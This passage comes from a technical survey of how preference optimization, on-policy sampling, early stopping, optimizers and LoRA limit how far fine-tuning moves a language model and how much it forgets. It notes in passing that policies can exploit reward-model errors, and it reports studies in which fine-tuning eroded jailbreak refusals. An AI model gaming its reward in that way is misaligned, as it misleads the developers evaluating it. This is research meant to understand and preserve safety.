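A simpler fix is to add the SFT loss to DPO, so that training also raises the probability of responses the reference model wrote. Averaged over the reference's responses, the SFT loss equals the forward KL from the reference plus a constant, so it restores a penalty on distance from the reference. Its coefficient α sets the strength of that penalty.

The theoretical argument for this method uses pessimism, which means choosing the policy that does best under the least favorable reward function that still fits the comparisons. That policy is hard to compute, so the derivation reverses the order and finds a single unfavorable reward function first, then the best policy for it. Both orders give the same answer if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, but the set of functions a neural network can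 represent is generally not convex.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of their earlier example. Here the model can represent only two reward functions, each of which favors a different rare answer. Both fit the comparisons equally well, and the likelihood term cannot separate them because the reference gives the two rare answers equal probability. Training may therefore choose the wrong one, whatever the value of α. The average of the two functions would value both rare answers at 0.5, and its best policy would nearly always give the decent answer, but the model cannot represent that average.

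Raising β makes the mistake less harmful, but the guaranteed loss then shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, far more slowly than χPO's. This worst case, built for the proof, rules out a general guarantee for DPO with a likelihood term but does not show how often the term helps in ordinary training.

### Scoring responses one at a time

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) takes its name from the psychologists whose theory of how people value gains and losses inspired it. As *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, it doesn't need pairs, only individual responses marked good or bad. Apart from a weight for each group, the loss is

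- 1 − σ( β · log-ratio − z₀ ) for a good response,
- 1 − σ( z₀ − β · log-ratio ) for a bad one,

where z₀ is β times the model's estimated KL from the reference.

The KL term z₀ in this loss acts as a moving baseline, not a penalty. A higher KL increases the loss on good responses and reduces it on bad ones. If the policy has drifted 20 nats on average, the loss on a good response falls below one half only when the response's log-ratio exceeds 20.

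The limit comes from the shape of σ, which flattens in both directions. A response has little effect on training once β times its log-ratio is far from z₀, whether the model fits that response very well or very badly. Lowering β widens the range over which a response keeps its influence. However, KTO does little to prevent probability from moving to responses outside the dataset. With β = 0.1, equal weights and z₀ near zero, the two models with a margin of 4 have total losses of 0.900 and 0.904, even though one of them moved its probability to such responses.

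### Moving the reference or renewing the pairs

Some methods keep the DPO loss and apply it in rounds. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the preferred responses come from an SFT dataset, and the previous round's model generates the rejected ones. That model is also the reference for the new round, so movement away from the original model accumulates across rounds, as it does when the reference is reset in reinforcement learning.

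Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, tie the reference back to the original model. Their reference is proportional to

(previous model)^α · (original model)^(1−α),

which is equivalent to splitting the KL penalty between the two models in the ratio α to 1 − α. With ordinary resets, the effective penalty toward the original model can fall to β/i after i rounds on the same reward. With the mixture, it never falls below (1 − α)β, so α = 0.9 allows no more movement than ten ordinary rounds. SPIN's rejected responses change every round, so this is only a guide. In tests on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the extra penalty improved performance on some tasks.

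The opposite approach keeps the reference fixed and collects new pairs from the current model. This matters for DPO's second gap, because a response that becomes more likely will start to appear in the data. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* with a 3-billion-parameter model, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They compared a DPO run on 77,000 existing pairs with one that started with 25,000 of those pairs and collected 52,000 new comparisons over three rounds.

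The run with new comparisons earned an average reward of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for ordinary DPO. On prompts from a different dataset, the averages were 2.46 and 1.71. Each round also achieved more reward than the previous one at the same KL from the original model. The same reward model labeled the pairs and scored the results, so some of the measured reward could come from exploiting its errors. In a partial check with GPT-4 as the judge, the new model won on 42 of 100 prompts and the ordinary DPO model won on 13, with 45 ties.

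### Losses with no reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference from the loss altogether. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l) − γ ),

where |y| is a response's length in tokens and γ is the target margin. They recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the target is a gap of 0.5 nats per token, or 100 nats between two 200-token responses.

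Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also has no reference. Let p be the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token. The ORPO loss is

−log p(y_w) − λ · log σ( log[odds of y_w / odds of y_l] ),

where the odds are p/(1 − p). The first term is a length-averaged SFT loss on the preferred response, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The SFT term discourages the preferred response from losing probability, but like any SFT loss it pulls the model toward the data, not toward its start. Raising λ weakens this pull relative to the comparison.

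Meng and colleagues compared these losses with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in four setups, tuning each method separately. On AlpacaEval 2, with scores adjusted for length, SimPO beat DPO in all four, and DPO beat IPO, KTO and ORPO. Win rates don't measure how far a model has moved, so in one setup they also measured KL from the starting model for SimPO and DPO. SimPO's KL was "reasonably small", and raising β reduced KL for both methods, though more sharply for DPO. Smaller values of β gave better win rates in that setup despite the higher KL.

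Meng and colleagues measured KL on held-out preferred responses, which can miss probability that has moved to responses unlike those in the data, where DPO's worst failures occur. They acknowledge that without regularization toward a reference, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's outputs degenerate.

They attribute the low KL to a small learning rate, preference data that cover many kinds of tasks, and language models' resistance to forgetting. In two of the setups, the starting model had also generated the training responses, so they were already likely under that model.

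Length normalization keeps SimPO from drifting toward long, repetitive text. Without it, SimPO's score on one Mistral model fell from 21.5 to 11.9. The target margin, γ, does not stop the model from moving, because SimPO's loss keeps falling after the margin passes its target, whereas IPO's loss rises. Increasing γ made the preferred responses less likely, and the win rate first rose and then fell.

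That leaves the learning rate, which is not part of the loss. Çağatan and Akgün tested it on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They cite 10⁻⁷ as the rate the SimPO paper recommends, although they note that one of the Llama 3 configurations used a higher rate than DPO. At 10⁻⁶, a rate that works for DPO, SimPO overoptimized at every margin they tried, including zero, and larger margins made the overoptimization worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, one-fifth of that rate, SimPO performed well.

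### SimPO's objective in online training

Çağatan and Akgün also asked whether SimPO's objective would keep a model stable when the model writes its own training responses. They begin from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability:

(average reward under π) + α · entropy(π).

The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/α), with no reference in it. Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model, as in the derivation of DPO, gives a loss that compares α · log π for the two responses. Setting α to β/|y| and adding γ by hand produces SimPO. (The match is exact when the two responses have the same length.)

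For responses up to a fixed length, an entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution over all possible token sequences. SimPO's implied objective therefore pulls the model toward random text rather than toward a reference model.

The researchers trained Pythia models on the summarization task with this objective and a learned reward model. GPT-4o mini compared their summaries with the dataset's. Before this training, the smaller model won 30–35% of these comparisons.

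| Model | Regularizer | Learning rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimized at every coefficient |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ | About 50–55% in well-behaved runs |
| 1B | None | 10⁻⁷ | About 50% |
| 2.8B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ or 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Severely overoptimized, no better than before training |
| 2.8B | KL penalty, well tuned | 10⁻⁶ | Strong |

The entropy bonus helped little even where training succeeded, since the 1B model did almost as well without it. Entropy fell and then leveled off in the successful runs but rose in the overoptimized ones. Tightening PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 did not fix the larger model's training. The KL penalty did not always prevent overoptimization either, since a run with a different coefficient also overoptimized.

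Without a KL penalty, KL from the starting model grew almost linearly for both model sizes and ended at nearly the same value. Only the 2.8B model collapsed, so KL alone did not predict the collapse.

These results make it unlikely that SimPO's stability comes from its objective. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the target margin γ act as substitutes for a reference. They observe that the reference's contribution to the DPO margin stayed within a narrow range during training, much like a constant γ. The evidence for the margin is weak, however, because they plotted batch averages, which hide differences between pairs, and their own offline runs became less stable as γ grew.

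The dataset is a more plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Moving online changed the source of the responses and introduced a learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. A cleaner test would apply the SimPO loss to fresh pairs from the current model, with the learning rate held constant. The findings also come from small models on one summarization task, and win rate on summaries doesn't measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

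## Sampling from the model's own outputs

When a model trains only on responses it has just generated, no update can directly favor a response it never generates. This limits how far the model moves, even if the loss includes no penalty or reference model. The limit depends on how training uses the samples, and for two simple procedures the distance has an exact formula.

### Picking the best of n

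Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference model, changes no weights, but it defines a new policy whose distance from the reference depends almost entirely on n. To see why, replace each response's score with its rank u among everything the reference might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the chosen responses gives a reverse KL of

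log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives upper bounds on how far best-of-n sampling moves from the reference model: log n − (n − 1)/n for reverse KL and n − 1 − log n for forward KL. The true distance is smaller when the reference often gives the same response to a prompt. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimate based on the probability of the chosen response.

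| n | Reverse KL, at most (nats) | Forward KL, at most (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 12.2 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 992 |

Best-of-n also caps the probability ratio, as a quantilizer does. It can only return one of the n responses drawn from the reference model, so no response becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the reference. If 0.01% of the reference model's responses are harmful, at most 0.16% of best-of-16 responses are, even if the reward model scores harmful responses higher. A reverse KL limit of 1.8 nats alone would allow a harm rate of about 26%.

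The cap applies to one round. If a developer trains the model to imitate its own best-of-16 choices perfectly, then repeats the process with each new model, four rounds are equivalent to best-of-65,536. That is about 10 nats from the original model. Sampling from the current model limits how far each round can move it, but the movement accumulates over rounds, as it does when developers keep resetting the reference.

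### Keeping only the correct answers

Rejection sampling draws responses until one passes a check. If the starting model's responses pass with probability s, every passing response becomes 1/s times as likely and every failing one gets probability zero. The reverse KL from the starting model is therefore −log s, which is 1.4 nats at a pass rate of 25% and 6.9 nats at 0.1%.

No policy that always succeeds can be closer. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove this by splitting the distance of any such policy q into two parts:

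KL(q ‖ start) = −log s + KL(q ‖ rejection-sampling policy).

The second part is zero only if q keeps the starting model's relative preferences among correct answers.

Even the solution closest to the reference model can be far from it. At a success rate of 0.1%, that solution makes responses that pass the check 1,000 times as likely, so a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 could rise to 1 in 10 if all the harmful responses passed. In practice, on-policy training has trouble starting on such a task, since only about 6% of groups of 64 samples would contain a correct answer.

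Forward KL behaves differently. A policy that never fails has an infinite forward KL from a starting model that sometimes does. For a model that succeeds with probability α instead of always, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives the smallest possible forward KL as

s · log(s/α) + (1 − s) · log[(1 − s)/(1 − α)].

Starting from a 25% success rate, the forward KL is 1.2 nats when training raises the success rate α to 90%, and 2.9 nats at 99%. Much of the forward KL at 99% therefore comes from removing the last few failures.

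### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning finds these nearby solutions without a penalty, and whether that explains why it seems to forget less than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For the language models, they used GRPO with a KL coefficient of zero and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. For comparison, they fine-tuned models on the same prompts, using correct solutions from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

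They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and older skills. For the language models, the older skills included common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. With reinforcement learning, scores on these skills barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing older skills, most sharply in mathematics. Using 7- and 14-billion-parameter models for the chemistry task did not improve the trade-off.

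To find what predicts forgetting, they used a setup small enough for hundreds of complete training runs. A three-layer network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, so that any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table gives the R² of a quadratic fit predicting forgetting from each quantity, where 1 is a perfect fit.

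| Measured change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |

Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL and found that models trained by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning fell on the same curve. The fit was looser for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. They call the relationship an empirical forgetting law.

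Measures of weight change predicted forgetting poorly, which matters because many earlier methods tried to prevent forgetting by keeping the weights near their old values. In these runs, a model could change its weights a lot and forget little, or change them little and forget a lot. The team also found that rounding explains the much-discussed observation that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights. In a more precise number format, the same training changed weights throughout the network, and the model performed equally well.

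If forward KL determines forgetting, supervised fine-tuning on the right labels should do as well as reinforcement learning. In the digit task, the ideal labels can be calculated by taking the network's own probabilities for the correct digits and rescaling them to add up to one. Fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning caused about the same amount. Forgetting therefore depended more on what the network learned to output than on the training algorithm.

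A further experiment on the chemistry questions tested two features of reinforcement learning separately, training on the model's own samples and using wrong answers as negative examples. GRPO has both features, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning has neither. The experiment added a simplified version of reinforcement learning that trained only on the model's own correct answers, and a version of SimPO that used fixed correct and incorrect answers. The simplified version retained about as much of the model's earlier ability as GRPO, while SimPO lost about as much as supervised fine-tuning. The two methods that trained on the model's own samples also reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL, which suggests that the source of the samples caused the difference.

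### Policy gradient need not find the nearest solution

Shenfeld and colleagues support the experiments by proving that policy gradient methods, including PPO and GRPO, converge to the policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy among all those that always succeed and that the model can represent. The proof treats training as alternating between applying rejection sampling to the current policy and fitting the model to the accepted responses.

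The theorem requires a pass-or-fail reward. With graded scores, training favors the highest-scoring output, and if the reward model gives the highest score to nonsense, the solution may be very far from the starting model. This fits Çağatan and Akgün's summarization runs, in which the policy generated its own samples and its KL from the starting model still grew almost linearly.

The theorem's condition on the model is harder to meet. The theorem is stated for a convex family of policies, but its proof uses an exponential family, in which multiplying powers of two policies and rescaling the result always gives another policy the model can represent. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally have this property. A language model also gives every response some probability, including wrong ones, so it can approach perfect success but never reach it.

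The proof also requires the fitting step to be nearly exact, and this condition fails even in a very simple case. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyze GRPO without a KL penalty when each possible answer has its own adjustable score. For two correct answers, the expected change in the logarithm of their probability ratio at each update is

η · A · K · (π(y₁) − π(y₂)),

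where η is the learning rate, A the weight on a correct answer and K the number of samples. This is positive whenever y₁ is the likelier answer, so its lead keeps growing. The nearest solution would have left the ratio alone.

Suppose the starting model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10%, and wrong answers otherwise. The closest policy that is always correct gives those two answers 75% and 25% of the time, and is 0.92 nats from the starting model. In this example, following the expected gradient until convergence puts all the probability on the more likely answer, which is 1.20 nats away. The gap would be much larger if the same 40% were spread over many wordings, with the most likely at 0.1%. A policy that always gave that wording would be 6.9 nats from the starting model.

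Lochab and colleagues confirmed the collapse in a small simulation with three correct answers. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning gives the largest boosts to correct answers that were already likely. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps declining without a KL term. An arbitrarily small KL penalty would in theory select the solution nearest the reference model, because the optimal policy under any KL penalty keeps the reference's odds between equally rewarded answers.

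This narrowing is only partial in larger models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and had another model sort its solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in the starting model's 16 attempts at the same question, though 16 attempts would miss many rare strategies.

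So the theorem doesn't closely describe ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiments support the weaker claim that training a model on its own samples usually leaves it closer to its starting point than training it on text from other sources.

### Fresh samples matter

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic game called Countdown. It uses two Llama and two Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The supervised data were correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the two larger models' gain on the trained task and average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points.

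| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

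These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. Setting the coefficient to zero made little difference, except when the Llama models trained on instructions. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare each response with the rest of its group, reduced the gains but kept forgetting low. So neither the penalty nor GRPO's way of scoring responses explains most of the advantage.

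Supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting. For the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama, forward KL reached 52 nats, compared with 2.6 for GRPO. The answers come from the rejection-sampling policy, which is the closest policy to the starting model that always succeeds, so a model that matched their distribution should stay close to its start. A likely reason for the forgetting is that the training set held at most five answers per prompt. Two passes over them can teach a model to reproduce those particular texts, which become less typical of the model as its weights change.

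Regenerating the data at the start of every pass largely solved the problem. In tests on the Qwen models, this version of supervised fine-tuning matched or beat the accuracy of training on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, with little or no forgetting. The samples can therefore come from slightly older weights, as long as they are regenerated as the model changes.

Chen and colleagues explain the benefit through the direction of KL, which is forward in supervised fine-tuning and reverse in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Forward KL is usually thought to preserve old behavior better because it spreads probability over everything in the target distribution. They tested this with bell curves on a line, one for old knowledge and another for the new task.

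When the model was a single curve, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL, consistent with the usual view. By the time the model had learned 90% of the new task, its overlap with old knowledge had fallen by 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. When the model had two curves, one already covering the old knowledge and one spare, reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new task and left the old one almost unchanged. Forward KL shifted probability from the old curve to cover the new task, and overlap fell by 0.12. The two-curve version seems the better analogy for a language model, which has many kinds of behavior, but it is still one-dimensional. In the same simulation, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting once the new task was far enough from the spare curve.

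Researchers still disagree about how much of the gap comes from sampling the model's own outputs. Some argue that well-tuned supervised fine-tuning closes it, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) finds that forgetting in distillation depends largely on the learning rate.

### How well KL predicts forgetting

Chen and colleagues also checked the forgetting law. Across their two smaller models, all methods and all tasks, the correlation between forward KL and the average drop was 0.52. A straight line would therefore explain about 27% of the variation, compared with 71% for Shenfeld and colleagues' curve. Reinforcement learning had the smallest KL and the least forgetting on every task, but the pattern was less regular among the supervised runs. For example, on general knowledge, the small Llama lost 34.6 points at a KL of 39 nats when it trained on its own answers, but only 28.9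 points at 48 nats when it trained on the larger model's.

The relationship between KL and lost points is even less consistent across tasks. The small Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3 nats after fine-tuning on general knowledge, while the small Llama lost nothing at 71 nats after reinforcement learning on arithmetic. Differences in response length may explain some of this, since KL adds up over tokens.

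The law held least well when models learned facts from documents. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned models on invented news articles and biomedical texts. Correlations between KL and the loss of mathematics or instruction following ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, though each was calculated from only six training methods. Having the model first rephrase the documents in its own words didn't reliably help, since the facts were still new to it. After training on the news articles, Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score fell from 85.5 to 75.5 with the original text and to 49.9 with its own rephrasings.

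One reason for these failures is that the law uses KL measured on prompts from the new task, whereas forgetting happens on other prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL on an earlier task's inputs bounds forgetting of that task. KL on the new task is easier to measure, but it predicts forgetting only if the model changes by related amounts on both sets of prompts, which is not mathematically guaranteed.

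In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training. The model trained by reinforcement learning retained more of its earlier skills, despite a larger KL from the starting model. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the original circuit, the set of heads that produces the model's answers, while the supervised model kept 52%. The researchers suggest that a model's outputs can change considerably while the computation behind its older skills survives.

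This is weak evidence against the law. Reinforcement learning began from the supervised model, so the experiment compares stopping after supervised training with continuing with another method. The researchers define KL on the tests of older skills instead of the new task, and they give no KL figures. They also found the circuit using chemistry questions, so the surviving heads may not be the ones behind the older skills. The experiment covers only one small model. It does show that a larger KL need not mean more forgetting, which is consistent with the proof in *RL Forgets!* because that proof sets only an upper limit.

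### What happened to refusals

Most of this evidence concerns capabilities rather than safety. The closest thing to a safety test in *RL's Razor* and the circuit study is TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but averaged them with the other tasks when reporting forgetting.

Cheng and colleagues report the same two tests separately. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics, using either reinforcement learning or solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The scores are refusal accuracy in percent, and higher is better.

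| Test and model | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, Qwen | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 |
| WildGuardTest, Gemma | 77.1 | 75.9 | 48.9 |
| WildJailbreak, Qwen | 29.4 | 21.0 | 3.9 |
| WildJailbreak, Gemma | 27.3 | 25.6 | 6.2 |

Reinforcement learning preserved refusals much better, but Qwen still lost about 8 points on each test, even though its training was unrelated to safety. The supervised figures probably overstate the effect of the data source. The supervised runs used a learning rate 50 times as high, and both supervised models scored zero on a yes-or-no test, which suggests that they had stopped answering in the expected form.

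Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models before and after training on five sets of harmful prompts. On average, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning on checkable answers and rose by 25 points after supervised fine-tuning. Their own reinforcement-learning runs used a small KL penalty, and the supervised models were public releases trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling.

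The average also doesn't show that the harmful rate rose after reinforcement learning in one group of models. Some of the starting models were specialized for mathematics and complied with most harmful requests, which left plenty of room for improvement. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, by contrast, refused most harmful requests. On the largest prompt set, its harmful rate was 9.9% before training and 15.7% after reinforcement learning, while the two supervised models built on it had rates of 27.5% and 50.3%. On the other four sets, reinforcement learning changed the rate by at most 2.5 points.

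Cho and colleagues prove that safety stays constant if safe responses are equally common among correct and incorrect answers, because reweighting by correctness then leaves the share of safe responses unchanged. But the proof applies to each prompt separately, and only mathematics and programming problems have rewards. Training on these problems changes refusals of harmful requests because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, and the proof does not cover this effect.

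*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) comes closest to testing the forgetting law on safety. It describes fine-tuning several models on grade-school math, with settings from mild to aggressive, and then scoring their responses for safety and helpfulness. Both scores fell as the per-token KL from the starting model grew, and they fell less in larger models.

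## Learning rate and stopping time in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning on text from other sources has no penalty and doesn't use the model's own samples, yet the model often ends up close to where it began. For a prompt x and a demonstration y*, the loss is

−Σ log π( next token of y* | x and the earlier tokens of y* ),

summed over the tokens of y*. The formula contains no reference model. The starting model matters only because training begins from its weights, so the distance the weights travel depends on the size of each step, which the learning rate η sets, and on the number of steps.

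### Stopping early as a penalty on distance

In simple models, stopping early has nearly the same effect as a penalty on distance from the starting weights. Suppose the loss is a quadratic bowl with its minimum at w*. Along a direction with curvature h, the loss is ½h(w − w*)², and each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance to w* by (1 − ηh). After t steps from a starting point w₀, the weight has covered a fraction

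1 − (1 − ηh)^t

of the way from w₀ to w*. Now suppose training runs to the end, but with a penalty of (λ/2)(w − w₀)². Setting the derivative h(w − w*) + λ(w − w₀) to zero gives a fraction of

h / (h + λ).

When ηth is small, the first fraction is about ηth and the second is about h/λ, so they are approximately equal if λ = 1/(ηt). With η = 0.01 and t = 100, the matching penalty has λ = 1.

| Curvature h | Distance covered after 100 steps | Distance covered under the penalty |
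|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 91% |

The penalty and early stopping both keep the weights near their starting values in flat directions, where moving them barely improves performance on the new task. In steep directions, the penalty still restrains the weights a little, while early stopping restrains them hardly at all.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) credits Bishop (1995) with the result for linear regression, and notes that it also applies when the penalty is centered on a nonzero starting point, as fine-tuning requires. The match is usually approximate. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) shows that the two methods become equivalent in a linear model only if each parameter has its own penalty strength. But the approximation is good. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018)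 proves that, with very small steps, the estimation risk after stopping is at most 1.69 times the risk under the matching penalty. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) extends the connection to logistic loss, which is closer to the loss of a language model and may have no finite minimum. Gao and colleagues saw a similar match in reinforcement learning, where the KL penalty affected true reward in the same way as stopping early.

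Experiments on language models contradict this theory's prediction that only the product ηt matters when steps are small. If the prediction held, a thousand steps at a rate of 0.001 would leave the weights almost exactly where a hundred steps at 0.01 would.

### A limit on weights is not a limit on behavior

For a small weight change Δθ, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, approximate the forward KL from the starting model on a given set of prompts as

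½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction of weight change affects the response probabilities on those prompts. Moving 0.1 along a direction with a Fisher value of 1,000 produces a KL of 5 nats. The same move along a direction with a value of 0.001 produces 0.000005 nats. A penalty on squared weight distance charges the same price for both.

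The curvature h in the table is computed on the new task, while F for refusals is computed on harmful prompts. Early stopping limits movement along directions that hardly affect the new task. If a direction strongly affects both the task and refusals, the weights still move along it all the way to the new task's optimum.

Springer and colleagues also explain why a loss of safety can look sudden. Even if fine-tuning at first moves at right angles to the directions that matter for refusals, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend the path toward them. The distance moved along those directions then grows with the square of training time. KL grows with the square of that distance, and so with the fourth power of time. If this held for a whole run, the damage one-tenth of the way through would be 1/10,000 of the final damage, and a test at that point would probably miss it. The theorem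 gives a lower bound that applies only early in training and under certain conditions on the curvature. The experiments confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions but did not test the fourth-power growth.

Experiments on reasoning models also show that a larger change in weights does not always mean a larger change in behavior. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning moved the weights much further than reinforcement learning did at the same learning rate. But undoing a random half of the supervised changes lowered average accuracy only from 29.3% to 28.4%, while undoing half of the smaller reinforcement-learning changes lowered it from 35.5% to 29.9%.

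Behavior can also change well before the knowledge behind it does. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), transformers learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that lacked some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules, but their internal representations of them deteriorated only after much longer training.

### Adaptive optimizers

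The classical result describes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the step for each weight. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, treat Adam as a refinement of sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount however small its gradient. Flat directions then lose the protection that their small gradients gave them. If the minimum in the example is one unit away in each direction, sign descent with steps of 0.01 reaches it in 100 steps whether the curvature is 0.1 or 10. Plain gradient descent would have covered only 9.5% of the distance in the flat direction in the same number of steps. Muon, a newer optimizer, instead limits how much each step can change a layer's output for an input of fixed length.

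Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on mathematics, general instructions and code, and compared optimizers across many learning rates. At the same performance on the new task, the model forgot least when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it, whether that was AdamW or Muon. It forgot significantly more with plain stochastic gradient descent. They attribute this to each optimizer shaping the region around the pretrained weights so that later steps with the same optimizer do less damage there. AdamW also did best on Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, but they had no Muon-pretrained model of that size to test.

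### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the trained matrix is

W + (α/r) · B A,

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a fixed scale. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains the assumption behind the method, which is that useful updates need few independent directions. With r = 32 and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

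In LoRA, the rank r limits how many independent directions a weight change can have, but not how large the change is. Doubling the matrix B doubles the change at the same rank, and even a rank-1 change can be large enough to alter every response. LoRA is an implicit limit because nothing in it measures distance from the starting model.

Whether LoRA appears to forget less than full fine-tuning depends on how researchers choose the learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites work in which LoRA shifted token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did, and other work in which it was more sensitive to the learning rate. Liu and colleagues reproduced the usual finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less only when they compared the methods at the single best learning rate for each. When they included all learning rates, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint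 that forgot less and learned at least as much. Lowering the learning rate therefore reduced forgetting more effectively than limiting the rank did. Higher LoRA ranks also gave better trade-offs between learning and forgetting than lower ones.

*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six adapter methods in twelve settings and finds that LoRA forgot least in all but three. In one of those three, the selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate for LoRA, which then forgot the most. LoRA's rank limit does not remove the need for an explicit regularization term. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA had lost about 5.5 points of earlier ability by the time it peaked on mathematics, and adding a regularizer reduced the forgetting and improved mathematics performance.

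### Learning rate matters at equal training loss

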